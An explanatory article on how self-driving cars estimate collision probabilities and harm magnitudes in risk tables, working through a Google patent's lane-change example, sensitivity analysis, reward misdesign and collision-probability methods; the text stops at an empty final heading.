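# Risk tables in self-driving vehicles: how their probabilities and magnitudes are estimated, and how the estimates go wrong

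## The risk table and the rule that acts on it

A self-driving car constantly has to choose between manoeuvres with uncertain outcomes, such as whether to change lanes, how much room to leave a cyclist and when to pull out. In one method, taken from risk analysis, the software lists the bad events that could follow from a manoeuvre, assigns each a probability and a severity, multiplies the two and adds up the products. A risk table is this list, with one event per row. The planner is the part of the driving software that compares possible paths and chooses one.

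*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a patent that Google filed in May 2012, gives a complete worked example. A car has stopped at a traffic light behind a large truck. The road has two lanes in each direction, the car is in the right lane, and the truck hides part of the traffic light from the car's camera. The car could move into the left lane, beside the truck, where the camera would have a clearer view. This would help the software detect when the light turns green. But changing lanes also carries risks, and the patent lists seven.

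| Bad event | Risk magnitude | Probability | Risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Getting hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Getting hit from behind by a vehicle approaching in the left-hand lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the middle of the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Losing information that the camera provides in the current position | 10 | 10% | 1 |
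| Losing information that another sensor provides in the current position | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Interference with a planned right turn at the light | 50 | 100% with a turn planned, 0% without | 50 or 0 |

The probability in each row is the chance that the event happens as a result of the move, on the way across or once the car is in the left-hand lane. The risk magnitude is a number for how bad the event would be. Multiplying the two gives the risk penalty for that event, so the truck contributes 5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5. The sum of the penalties is the risk cost of the move.

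Magnitudes have no natural unit, such as dollars or injuries, so only their ratios matter. Teller and Lombrozo give a collision with an oncoming vehicle a magnitude of 20,000, which means they count it as four times as bad as a collision with the truck and a fifth as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Multiplying every magnitude by ten, along with the benefit of the move and the score it has to reach, would not change any decision.

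The 0.01% probability and the 100,000 magnitude are easy to pair by mistake, but they belong to different risks. The 0.01% applies to the truck and to the oncoming vehicle, while the pedestrian has the magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%. Multiplying 0.01% by 100,000 would give a penalty of 10, more than all the other penalties combined when the car has no turn to make. The correct penalty for the pedestrian is 1. The largest collision penalty is 3, for a vehicle coming from behind, which has a tenth of the pedestrian's magnitude but thirty times the probability.

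### Working the decision

The calculation weighs the risk against the expected benefit, which here is better knowledge of the light. Teller and Lombrozo give full knowledge of the light's state a value of 100 for the process that decides when to accelerate. The car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from behind the truck and would have a 90% chance from the left-hand lane, so the move would raise the expected value of the information from 60 to 90, a gain of 30.

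Subtracting the risk cost from the expected benefit gives the score, and the car makes the move if the score is above a threshold, the minimum that an action has to beat:

score = expected benefit − (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ)

Here p is the probability and m the magnitude of each bad event. If the car is going straight, the total risk is 0.5 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 8, and the score is 30 − 8 = 22. This is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the route includes a right turn at the light, the left-hand lane is the wrong one, and the penalty of 50 raises the total risk to 58. The score falls to −28, so the car stays in its lane.

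The penalty for having to reroute decides the outcome, even though its magnitude of 50 looks trivial next to 100,000. Rerouting is certain and the crashes are very unlikely, so after multiplying magnitudes by probabilities, the four collision penalties add up to only 6.5, and rerouting counts for almost eight times as much. A certain loss of 50 equals a 1 in 2,000 chance of a loss of 100,000, so a planner using these magnitudes would be indifferent between rerouting and a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian, a tradeoff that few people would defend if they saw it written down.

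Adding the penalties gives the total expected loss whether or not the events are independent, provided that each magnitude covers only the harm of its own row. If a car is hit from behind and pushed into a pedestrian, for example, one row counts the harm from the rear collision and another counts the harm to the pedestrian.

The benefit of 30 in the example is a difference between two lanes, but the risk cost of 8 is the whole risk of being in the left-hand lane, with nothing subtracted for the risk of staying behind the truck. If the risk cost of the right-hand lane were 3, the move would add only 5, and the score would be 25 instead of 22. Teller and Lombrozo also describe a version in which the risk cost is the difference between the two lanes. In one passage, though, they subtract the new lane's risk from the current lane's, which, taken literally, gives a more dangerous lane a negative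 cost and so raises the score. They subtract in the correct order in an earlier passage of the same patent.

### What the patent leaves out

None of this explains where 5,000 or 0.01% comes from. Teller and Lombrozo mention "historical and/or learnt data" as a basis for estimating how much the car would learn by changing lanes, but for the risks they say only that the vehicle "may determine" a probability and a magnitude. The reasons they give for the entries support only a rough ordering. The truck is unlikely to swerve because it has stopped at the light, and a collision with a pedestrian has a higher magnitude than one with a vehicle because it is worse. These are sensible reasons for ranking the rows, but they don't determine whether the truck's probability should be 0.01% or 0.0001%.

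The probabilities also lack details needed to estimate them. One is the period of time they cover. A car that waits in the left-hand lane for forty seconds is more likely to be hit than one that waits for four, yet the table has a single figure for both. Another is what the sensors have already reported. The 0.03% for a vehicle from behind assumes that the sensors have not detected one approaching, so it is mostly the chance that they have missed one or that one arrives soon after, and it depends on how good the sensors are. If an approaching vehicle were in plain view, the row would need a very different number.

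A probability in the table is a claim about how often something happens, so in principle somebody could check it by counting. If 0.01% is right for the truck, about one such lane change in 10,000 ends with the truck hitting the car. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Counting can't confirm that a pedestrian should have a magnitude of 100,000. Injury data can show what usually happens to a person hit by a car at a given speed, but how heavily to weigh that outcome against a missed turn is a value judgement.

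### The status of the numbers

Google's patent describes the details of the scene as being there "for illustrative purposes", and its probabilities are inconsistent. In an earlier passage about changing lanes near a traffic light, Teller and Lombrozo put the chance of hitting a pedestrian at 0.1% in the lane nearest the curb and 0.07% in the lane nearest the middle of the road. The table gives 0.001% for much the same event. A gap of seventy to a hundred times would be alarming in an engineering document, but it is harmless here because the figures only demonstrate the arithmetic. The patent's claims, which define what the owner has rights over, contain no magnitudes or probabilities and cover only the procedure of multiplying, adding and comparing.

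Some press coverage has given the magnitudes more prominence than this warrants. The cycling news site road.cc, relaying a report by Autonews, listed the magnitudes 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 without their probabilities. It also repeated that hitting a pedestrian was 25 times worse than getting hit by the truck, although the correct figure is 20. The same report did add that Google was using the numbers only to demonstrate how its algorithm works.

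The US patent office granted the patent in July 2014. A continuation with the same title, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), reprints the table unchanged. Later patents in the family went to Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. One of these, also with the same title (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022), describes the method again, and Justia's *Patents Assigned to Waymo LLC* lists another from January 2025. Google and then Waymo have therefore thought the idea worth protecting for more than a decade, but this is weak evidence that their cars use it. Companies patent methods that they use, might use or want to keep from others, and no patent in this family shows that a vehicle has ever used a magnitude of 5,000 for a truck.

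### From a table to a planner's costs

In the 2014 version of the patent, the car either changes lanes or does not. In the continuation, Teller and Lombrozo let the software choose how far to move, for example by edging left by between one millimetre and two metres to see past the vehicle in front. Because the risk changes with the distance, a single row per event in the table is no longer enough. They propose either calculating the risk cost at a sample of distances or using a formula that gives the risk cost for any distance. If a large movement is too risky for the information it would bring, the software can try a smaller one.

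Planners in current research rarely store a table, and most work like that formula. They generate many candidate paths and evaluate each with a cost function, which gives the path a single number, where lower is better. The function includes terms for risk, comfort and progress. Some planners also need the risk term to be smooth. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) requires this because many solvers find the best path by following gradients, and a table whose values jump from one row to the next has no useful gradient.

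*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) is the closest research to the patent's table. Like the table, it uses both a probability and a magnitude, defining risk as collision probability times estimated harm. Harm ranges from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The planner calculates this risk for every other road user at each moment along every candidate path. It then takes the highest risk at any moment, whereas the patent would add up penalties. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) also combines probability with severity. It allows different severities for different collision configurations, much as the patent has separate magnitudes for the truck, the oncoming vehicle and the vehicle behind. However, the paper's worked example calculates severity from a model of kinetic energy, whereas the patent's table uses fixed entries.

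In other planners the columns are harder to find. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) deals with places where a parked vehicle or a building may hide someone, and minimises a total of four costs:

total = w₁ × smoothness + w₂ × reaching the target + w₃ × risk + w₄ × collision

The risk term adds up R × v² along the path, where R is a learned risk score for that part of the road and v is the car's speed. It has no list of bad events and no magnitude specific to pedestrians. Instead, the squared speed and the weight w₃ together fill the role of the magnitudes. Squaring the speed heavily penalizes driving fast through a risky area, and w₃ sets how much risk the planner will accept for a smoother or quicker drive. The patent makes the same trade-off between a missed turn and a collision. A reader of the patent can find the relative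 weight of those two outcomes by dividing one table entry by the other, but here the relative weight of risk depends on the weights, the learned scores and the speed together.

A planner can also use a chance constraint, a rule that rejects any plan whose estimated collision probability exceeds a fixed limit, however large the benefit. The patent's rule has no such limit, so a big enough benefit can outweigh any risk cost. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes close to combining the two approaches. Below a collision probability of 0.05, the cost rises with the probability at a rate set by an adjustable weight. Above 0.05, a very large penalty with a fixed weight applies. A large language model retunes the cost function when the car enters a new scenario or receives a new query, so the adjustable weight, which corresponds to the patent's magnitudes, can change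 during a drive.

A risk limit can be set too low. Many planners aim for zero collision risk, but *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* points out that human drivers routinely tolerate a small risk. A planner that tolerates none may find no feasible path in ordinary traffic and stop the car.

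## How wrong an entry can be before the decision changes

Nobody knows the probabilities in a risk table exactly, so it helps to know how large an error would change the decision. When the car in the patent's example is going straight, its score of 22 is 12 above the threshold. The risk cost can therefore rise by 12, from 8 to 20, before the score falls to the threshold.

If only one row is wrong, its penalty can use up all of that room. Multiplying a penalty by k adds (k − 1) × penalty to the risk cost, and setting this equal to 12 gives the factor at which the car stops changing lanes:

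break-even factor = 1 + 12 / penalty

For any other decision, the gap between its score and its threshold replaces the 12. A penalty is a probability times a magnitude, so the same factor applies to an error in either one.

| Bad event | Penalty | Break-even factor | Break-even probability | Break-even magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.5 | 25 | 0.25% | 125,000 |
| Oncoming vehicle | 2 | 7 | 0.07% | 140,000 |
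| Vehicle from behind | 3 | 5 | 0.15% | 50,000 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 13 | 0.013% | 1,300,000 |
| Losing camera information | 1 | 13 | none | 130 |
| Losing other sensor information | 0.5 | 25 | none | 50 |

The decision is most sensitive to the row for the vehicle from behind, because that row has the largest penalty. Changing the probabilities in the two rows for lost information can't change the decision. Even if the car were certain to lose the camera's information, the penalty would only rise from 1 to 10 and the score would still be 13.

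The missed turn has no break-even factor because its probability is 0% when the car is going straight, and zero times any factor is still zero. But if there were a 24% chance that the passenger would change the destination and need the right turn, the penalty would be 12 and the car should stay where it is.

These factors assume that every other entry is correct, but errors in the four collision rows could easily share a cause, such as a sensor that misses objects in heavy rain. The four penalties add up to 6.5, and the decision changes if they reach 18.5, which would happen if all four probabilities were too low by a factor of about 2.85. The patent's own figures for hitting a pedestrian differ by more than that. With the 0.07% that Teller and Lombrozo give elsewhere, the pedestrian's penalty would be 70 and the score −47.

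With a right turn on the route, the same collision errors hardly matter. The score is −28, and it would rise only to −21.5 even if all four collision probabilities were zero. For the decision to change, the magnitude of the missed turn would have to drop from 50 to below 12.

### Errors in the benefit

Much smaller errors in the benefit estimates change the decision. If the car can already read the light correctly 72% of the time from behind the truck instead of 60%, the benefit falls from 30 to 18 and the score falls to 10, which is no longer above the threshold. This increase of a fifth has the same effect as multiplying the pedestrian's probability by 13. The score also falls to 10 if the chance of reading the light from the left-hand lane is 78% instead of 90%, or if knowing the light's state is worth 60 instead of 100.

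However, the percentages for the light are also much easier to measure. A few hundred stops behind trucks would be enough to tell 60% from 72%, while a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes far more driving to check. The patent's rule treats both kinds of estimate as equally reliable. *Risk Management* (2017), a talk by the transport researcher Noah Goodall, describes a patent that weighs costs against benefits before an optional move to get better data, and adds that the calculation should also consider uncertainty.

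A large break-even factor can also be misleading. With a factor of 13, the estimated risk of hitting the pedestrian could be almost 13 times too low without changing the decision. This is partly because the table is so permissive that the car would accept a risk of almost 1 in 7,700 of hitting a pedestrian in exchange for a better view of a traffic light.

### Exchange rates between the rows

Whether the table is too permissive depends on the ratios between its values. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes changes to a set of costs that don't affect decisions, such as multiplying them all by the same positive number. Multiplying the patent's magnitudes, benefit and threshold all by the same positive number likewise leaves its decisions unchanged.

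Elkan also shows that adding the same constant to every cost does not change the decision, but this result does not apply to the patent's table. In Elkan's setting, every outcome of every choice has a cost, so the constant raises the expected cost of all choices equally. The patent's table has no row for the outcome in which nothing bad happens, so that outcome implicitly has a magnitude of zero. Adding 100 to every magnitude in the table would raise the risk cost by about 35 when the car is going straight, mostly through the two rows for lost information, and the car would stay in its lane.

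The benefit needs a unit as well. Teller and Lombrozo suggest measuring the benefit and the risk cost in the same unit, but they also allow different ones, in which case subtracting one from the other requires a conversion rate. If full knowledge of the light were worth 1 instead of 100, and the magnitudes stayed the same, the benefit would be 0.3 and the car would not change lanes.

The table assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian and a value of 100 to a full reading of a traffic light, so the harm of one collision equals the benefit of 1,000 full readings, or of about 3,300 lane changes like the one in the example.

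Similar exchange rates exist in reinforcement learning, which trains driving software by trial and error to maximize reward. The penalties in a reward function act as magnitudes, while the probabilities come from how often each event happens in training. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car receives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Under these rewards alone, a car that arrived on three trips out of eight and hit a pedestrian on the other five would total zero, the same as a car that never moved. The paper's reward function also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness. A separate limit on risk, which is common in safe reinforcement learning, could rule out such driving.

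Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to published reward functions. They compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher total. They then added a successful trip and calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would need for driving to score as well as staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US.

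These reward functions came from research papers, and one was for a racing video game, so the results are weak evidence about cars on public roads. Researchers also have a practical reason to keep penalties low, because a large penalty for each crash may teach a new driving system never to move. Knox and colleagues respond that researchers can start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

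### Why behaviour does not reveal which number is wrong

A car's decisions depend on the product of probability and magnitude, so you can't tell from them which of the two is wrong. Suppose the software estimates the chance of hitting a pedestrian at a tenth of its true value, and the engineers have set the magnitude ten times too high. The two errors cancel, so the penalty is correct and the car drives exactly as it would with two correct numbers. If both errors are the same in every situation, watching the car won't reveal them, and somebody has to check the calibration of the probabilities directly.

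The errors become noticeable when somebody fixes only one of them. If a better sensor corrects the probability but the magnitude stays the same, every pedestrian penalty becomes ten times too large. In the patent's example, the score would fall from 22 to 13. The car would still change lanes, but where the margin was smaller, it could reject a maneuver worth making.

This can easily happen when engineers adjust magnitudes until the driving looks right. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions had tuned the weights or revised the terms by trial and error until the software learned to drive acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that this may fit the reward function to the conditions and learning algorithm used in the tests. The weights can then compensate for faults elsewhere in the system, and nobody knows what will happen when the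 conditions change.

Tuning also makes it unclear who is responsible for which number. In Goodall's talk, engineers and other experts calculate the probabilities, while elected officials, regulators and juries determine the magnitudes. He recommends keeping the two roles separate. If engineers have raised a magnitude to make up for a weak sensor, a regulator who approves it can't tell how much of the number reflects the value of avoiding harm and how much corrects for the sensor.

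### Why averages cannot simply be multiplied

Even a correct average probability and a correct average magnitude can give the wrong penalty. Suppose the pedestrian entry's probability of 0.001% and magnitude of 100,000 are averages over two equally common situations, slow traffic and fast traffic.

| Situation | Probability | Magnitude | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.0002% | 20,000 | 0.04 |
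| Fast | 0.0018% | 180,000 | 3.24 |
| Average | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1.64 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1, as in the patent. But the average of the two penalties is 1.64, and this is the true expected loss. The difference arises because the more likely collisions are also the more severe ones. In general,

average penalty = average probability × average magnitude + covariance

where the covariance measures how far probability and magnitude rise and fall together. Here it is 0.64.

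A single row can still give the correct penalty, but only if its magnitude is the average severity of the collisions that happen, not the average over all situations. In this example, nine out of ten collisions happen in fast traffic, so the correct magnitude is 0.1 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 180,000 = 164,000. Multiplying this by the probability of 0.001% gives a penalty of 1.64.

An error of this size wouldn't change the patent's decision by itself. If it affected all four collision rows, their penalties would rise from 6.5 to about 10.7 and the score would fall to about 17.8. But it would leave less room for other mistakes. If the probabilities were also too low by a factor of about 1.7, correcting them would be enough to keep the car in its lane. The error can also be much larger. If all the collisions and all the harm occurred in one situation in ten, multiplying the averages would understate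 the penalty tenfold.

The product of the averages can also be too high. If collisions were more common in slow traffic, for example because cars bump into each other in queues, the two situations would swap probabilities. The true penalty would then be 0.36, and the product of the averages would be almost three times that.

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) raises the same problem with a formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies three estimates without adjusting for correlations among them. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that the missing correlations can reverse the order in which the formula ranks risks. Much of the criticism concerns attackers who know things that analysts don't, which has little bearing on traffic, but the point about correlations is arithmetic and applies here too.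 If the software multiplied averages, it would rank a risk with a steady penalty of 1.3 above the pedestrian, when the correct calculation would put it below.

Software can avoid much of the error by calculating severity for each situation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts fixed, hand-set collision penalties with penalties that rise with the car's speed at impact. A fixed penalty is the same for a slow bump as for a crash at full speed.

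### Events missing from the list

An event missing from the table adds nothing to the risk cost, just as if its probability or magnitude were zero. Break-even factors can't reveal this error, because each one applies only to a row already in the table.

Teller and Lombrozo's table leaves out several events they mention elsewhere in the patent, including running off the road, hitting a police car or ambulance, and annoying the passengers. It also has no row for a cyclist or motorcyclist riding between the lanes. A missing row would change the decision if its penalty were at least 12. An event as bad as hitting a pedestrian would reach that penalty at a probability of 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,300. Annoying the passengers is much less serious but much more likely, and would reach the same penalty with a magnitude of 20 and a probability of 60%.

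Knox and colleagues describe a similar case in reinforcement learning. If a reward function includes progress towards the destination but leaves out the passengers' experience, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly, because the function doesn't penalize this. The opposite mistake is to count the same harm twice. In their example, a function penalizes both collisions and repair costs, so it counts damage to the car under both.

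Leaving a benefit out of the table makes the car too reluctant to make the move. Teller and Lombrozo describe a second use for a clear view of the light. If the car can estimate how long the light will stay red, it can point its camera elsewhere in the meantime. They value knowledge of the light at 50 for this purpose, which adds 15 points to the move's benefit, for a total of 45. The risk cost could then rise by 27 instead of 12 before the decision changed, and the break-even factor for the pedestrian would go from 13 to 28.

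### The risk of staying put

Staying in the right-hand lane also carries risks. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car stopped in traffic as a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 miles per hour. The other car will hit it if it stays where it is. Moving into the next lane avoids the collision, but the distracted driver may then continue through the crosswalk and hit a pedestrian, so the choice also affects who bears the risk. Adding the risks into a single total hides this, because a lower risk to the passengers can offset a higher risk to the pedestrian.

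To compare two options, the software has to measure both from the same baseline. Elkan illustrates this with a published table of costs for bank loans. The cost is 5 for lending to somebody who defaults, 1 for refusing somebody who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. But refusing an applicant costs the bank the same whether or not they would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. They differ because one treats a missed profit as a loss, which uses a different baseline from the other entries.

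The patent's table mixes baselines too, even within the risk cost. The rows for lost information and the missed turn describe what changes when the car leaves its lane, while the four collision rows give the full risk in the new lane. If the risk of being hit from behind were the same in both lanes, its penalty of 3 should cancel out of the comparison.

The choice of baseline can reverse a decision. The patent's other pedestrian figures are 0.1% for the lane nearest the curb, where the car is waiting, and 0.07% for the lane nearest the middle. With a magnitude of 100,000, the penalties are 100 and 70. If the other rows add 7 in the new lane, as in the table, and staying carries no other risk, the total penalty is 100 for staying and 77 for moving.

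| How the software calculates the risk cost | Risk cost | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lane only | 77 | −47 | Stay |
| New lane minus current lane | −23 | 53 | Move |
| Current lane minus new lane | 23 | 7 | Stay |

The second calculation is correct if the aim is to compare the two lanes. Moving lowers the total risk and gives the car a better view of the light, so the car should move. The first calculation leaves out the danger of staying. The third uses the reversed subtraction from the patent's detailed description, which counts a reduction in risk against the move.

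The patent's claims mention only a risk cost "indicative of a change in risk" and do not specify the order. A programmer who followed the detailed description literally would build a car that stays in the more dangerous lane with the worse view.

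## How a collision probability is computed

The patent's table lists the chance of getting hit by the truck as 0.01%, with no derivation. To produce such a number while driving, the software has to detect the truck, estimate its position and the likely error in that estimate, and predict how it will move. It then has to calculate how likely the car's outline is to overlap the truck's, and combine the results over time and across all other road users. Each step needs an assumption, and a wrong assumption makes the final probability too high or too low.

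For example, suppose the car has moved into the left-hand lane and is 1.12 metres from the side of the truck. The software reports a standard deviation of 0.30 metres for this gap, which means that about two thirds of its errors should be smaller than 30 centimetres. These two invented figures give a collision probability of 0.01%.

### Detecting and classifying

Road users that the sensors miss add nothing to the probability, so a missed detection makes the estimate too low, while a false detection makes it too high. Software can also carry a doubtful detection through the calculation instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. In *CoSel* (2026), the planner calculates the probability that the car can keep to a candidate path by multiplying one term for each road user:

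term = (1 − e) + e × (probability that its movement does not conflict with the path)

The calculation treats e as the probability that the road user is really there. Suppose e is 0.2 for a shape that might be a pedestrian, and a real pedestrian in that place would have a 5% chance of crossing the car's path. The shape then adds about 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%, to the collision probability. The shape would add nothing if an earlier stage of the software discarded every detection with e below 0.5.

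The class of an object determines its assumed size and how it can move. The risk model in *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) does not give pedestrians a large uncertainty along their direction of travel. If software with such a model mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian, it would consider too narrow a range of positions for the cyclist and underestimate the probability of a collision with a car crossing further ahead.

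### Estimating the position and its error

Tracking software combines successive measurements into a best estimate of the object's position and a covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together. The software usually assumes that the errors follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on zero. A constant offset in a sensor violates this assumption and can make the computed collision probability too high or too low. If the covariance is too small, the computed probability is too low when the best estimate predicts a miss.

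The collision probability also depends on the other vehicle's heading. A one-degree error in heading shifts the estimated position of the end of a ten-metre truck sideways by about 9 centimetres. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, treat heading as uncertain and point out that other methods often neglect it. They assume that errors in position and heading are independent, which is doubtful if a tracker infers the heading from the change in position.

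The car's own position is also uncertain. According to *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026), many planners of the type studied there treat the robot's own state as exactly known, which leads to overconfident estimates. An error in the car's position on the map may not matter if a sensor measures the gap to the truck directly. But the car can also stray from its planned path, which changes the gap.

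### Predicting the movement

A trajectory prediction is a probability distribution over where another road user will be in the next few seconds. Tolksdorf and colleagues consider prediction the largest source of uncertainty. In *CoSel*, the average error of the predictor's best path is 0.5 metres over the first two seconds but reaches 2.0 metres at four seconds, more than half the width of a lane. The best path is normally the predicted path closest to what happened. The car can't know in advance which path that will be, so the errors it has to deal with are larger.

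Many predictors give several possible paths, called modes, each with its own probability and spread. If a driver may pass a traffic island on either side, a single Gaussian would be centred on the island, overstating the risk there and understating it on the two paths the driver might take. Leaving out a mode, such as an illegal U-turn, makes the collision probability too low for any plan that conflicts with it.

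### The overlap integral

A collision at time t means that the outlines of the two vehicles overlap. Let x and y be the position of the other vehicle relative to the car, θ its heading, and C the set of all combinations of the three in which the outlines overlap. The collision probability is the share of the predicted distribution that lies inside C:

P(t) = ∭ p(x, y, θ; t) dx dy dθ, taken over C

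Some methods use a shortcut and integrate the product of two position distributions, one for each vehicle. This gives a density per square metre, which the software must multiply by the area in which the vehicles would collide to get a probability. The result is accurate only if this area is small compared with the spread of the position errors.

The full integral has no simple formula when both vehicles are rectangles. The software can instead use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of random positions and headings from the distribution and counting how many produce an overlap. This works for any shape, but it is slow and gives a slightly different answer each time, and any one of those answers may be too low.

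Another option is to replace the rectangles with circles. Two circles collide when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, R, so the heading drops out and the calculation becomes an integral of a two-dimensional Gaussian over a disc of radius R. If the circles cover the whole vehicle, the probability can only come out too high. Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with several overlapping circles. For a vehicle of length l and width w, n circles need a radius of

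r = √((l / 2n)² + (w / 2)²)

Tolksdorf and colleagues used a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide. A single circle enclosing it has a radius of 2.46 metres and sticks out 1.46 metres on each side. In one test, two of these cars pass in opposite directions with 1.5 metres between them. Their circles overlap, which would count as a collision even though the pass is ordinary. Using three circles per car reduces the radius to 1.25 metres, and they found almost no benefit from using more.

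Even three circles can greatly change a very small probability. They stick out by up to 25 centimetres, and narrowing the gap to the truck by that much would raise the estimate from 0.01% to about 0.2%.

*MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026) uses one smaller circle per vehicle and slides it along the centreline to the point closest to the other vehicle. The circle leaves part of the vehicle uncovered, so the method can miss collisions when the other vehicle is pointing in an unexpected direction. The paper's bound on the missed probability reached 49.6% in a test where the heading had a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The method can also overestimate the collision probability. In a test with little uncertainty about heading, it gave 32.5%, while Monte Carlo simulation gave 2.3%.

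Kern and Birkner suggest adding a safety distance that limits the missed probability to 0.3%. For their cars, their formula gives about 15 centimetres when the standard deviation of the heading is 0.1 radians, but about 41 metres when it is 0.5 radians. The correction is only practical when the car's estimate of the other vehicle's heading is fairly precise.

The approximation can also ignore too much of the vehicle's size. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) mentions methods that treat the robot's volume as negligible, and warns that some approximations underestimate the collision probability and so allow unsafe plans. If the car beside the truck were modelled as a single point at its centre, the calculated gap would grow by a metre and the probability would fall below one in a trillion.

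### The Gaussian case and its tails

When two vehicles are side by side, a one-dimensional calculation is often enough. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) derives an upper bound on the collision probability by replacing the disc with everything on one side of a straight line. For a single Gaussian, this leaves the probability that the error exceeds the gap:

P = Φ(−g / σ)

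Here g is the gap, σ is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A collision probability of 0.01% requires a gap of 3.72 standard deviations, which is 1.12 metres if σ is 0.30 metres. The estimate is very sensitive to errors in g or σ.

| What the software got wrong | True probability | Compared with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | 1 |
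| The truck is 10 cm closer | 0.035% | 3.5 times |
| It left out an independent error of 0.20 m in the car's own position | 0.10% | 10 times |
| The true spread is 1.25 times the reported one | 0.146% | 15 times |
| The errors have the same variance but follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom | 0.38% | 38 times |

In the last row, the reported standard deviation is correct and only the shape of the distribution is wrong. A Student t distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large errors are more common. But the probability of an error larger than one standard deviation toward the car is only 9% under this t distribution, compared with 16% under the Gaussian. An engineer who checked only errors of this size might conclude that the Gaussian overestimated the risk.

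The difference is large enough to change the lane-change decision in the patent. With a magnitude of 5,000 for the truck, a probability of 0.146% raises the penalty from 0.5 to 7.3 and lowers the score from 22 to about 15, so the car still changes lanes. At 0.38%, the penalty is 19 and the score is about 3.5, below the threshold of 10, so the car does not change lanes.

In the one-sided formula, a larger spread always raises the probability, but in the full overlap integral, a very large spread can lower it. Tolksdorf and colleagues derive their fast method in detail only for Gaussian errors and leave other distributions to future work.

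### Combining the time steps

The overlap integral gives the probability of a collision at a single moment, but the car needs the probability for the whole manoeuvre. Suppose the car stays beside the truck for four seconds, and the software calculates a probability of 0.01% at each of 40 steps, a tenth of a second apart.

The 40 per-step probabilities are not enough to calculate the probability of at least one collision, which also depends on how the steps are related. If the steps are independent, it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰, or about 0.4%. If they are fully dependent, so that a truck that hits the car at one step would hit it at every step, it is 0.01%.

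The simplest rule is to add up the probabilities for each step. The sum, here 0.4%, is called a union bound, or Boole's inequality, and it can't be lower than the true probability of a collision at at least one of the 40 moments. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) explains that adding treats collisions at different steps as mutually exclusive, while multiplying the chances of avoiding each one treats them as independent. Another rule takes the highest probability at any step, here 0.01%, which can't be higher than that true probability.

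Neither independence nor mutual exclusion is realistic when the steps are a tenth of a second apart, because a truck that is too close at one step will probably still be too close at the next. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tested predictors on 39,829 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, with a stationary obstacle placed near each vehicle's true path. In the paper's own predictor, the same random errors affected the whole trajectory, so collisions at neighbouring steps were strongly correlated. This predictor performed better in the test than one that added independent noise at each step.

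The sum also depends on how often the software calculates the risk. A step every twentieth of a second would give 80 steps and a sum of 0.8%, although nothing on the road had changed. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes the sum as extremely conservative but notes that such approximations may still rank paths well by risk. Ranking is enough for a planner that only has to find the safest path. But the absolute probability matters in the patent's rule, because the software subtracts the risk from a benefit.

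Longer steps cause a different error. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) points out that even the sum is not guaranteed to overestimate the collision probability, because it ignores collisions between steps. Two 4.5-metre cars approaching head-on at a combined 30 metres per second overlap for only 0.3 seconds if the model lets them pass through each other. With half a second between steps, the software could miss the collision.

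### From a probability to a rate

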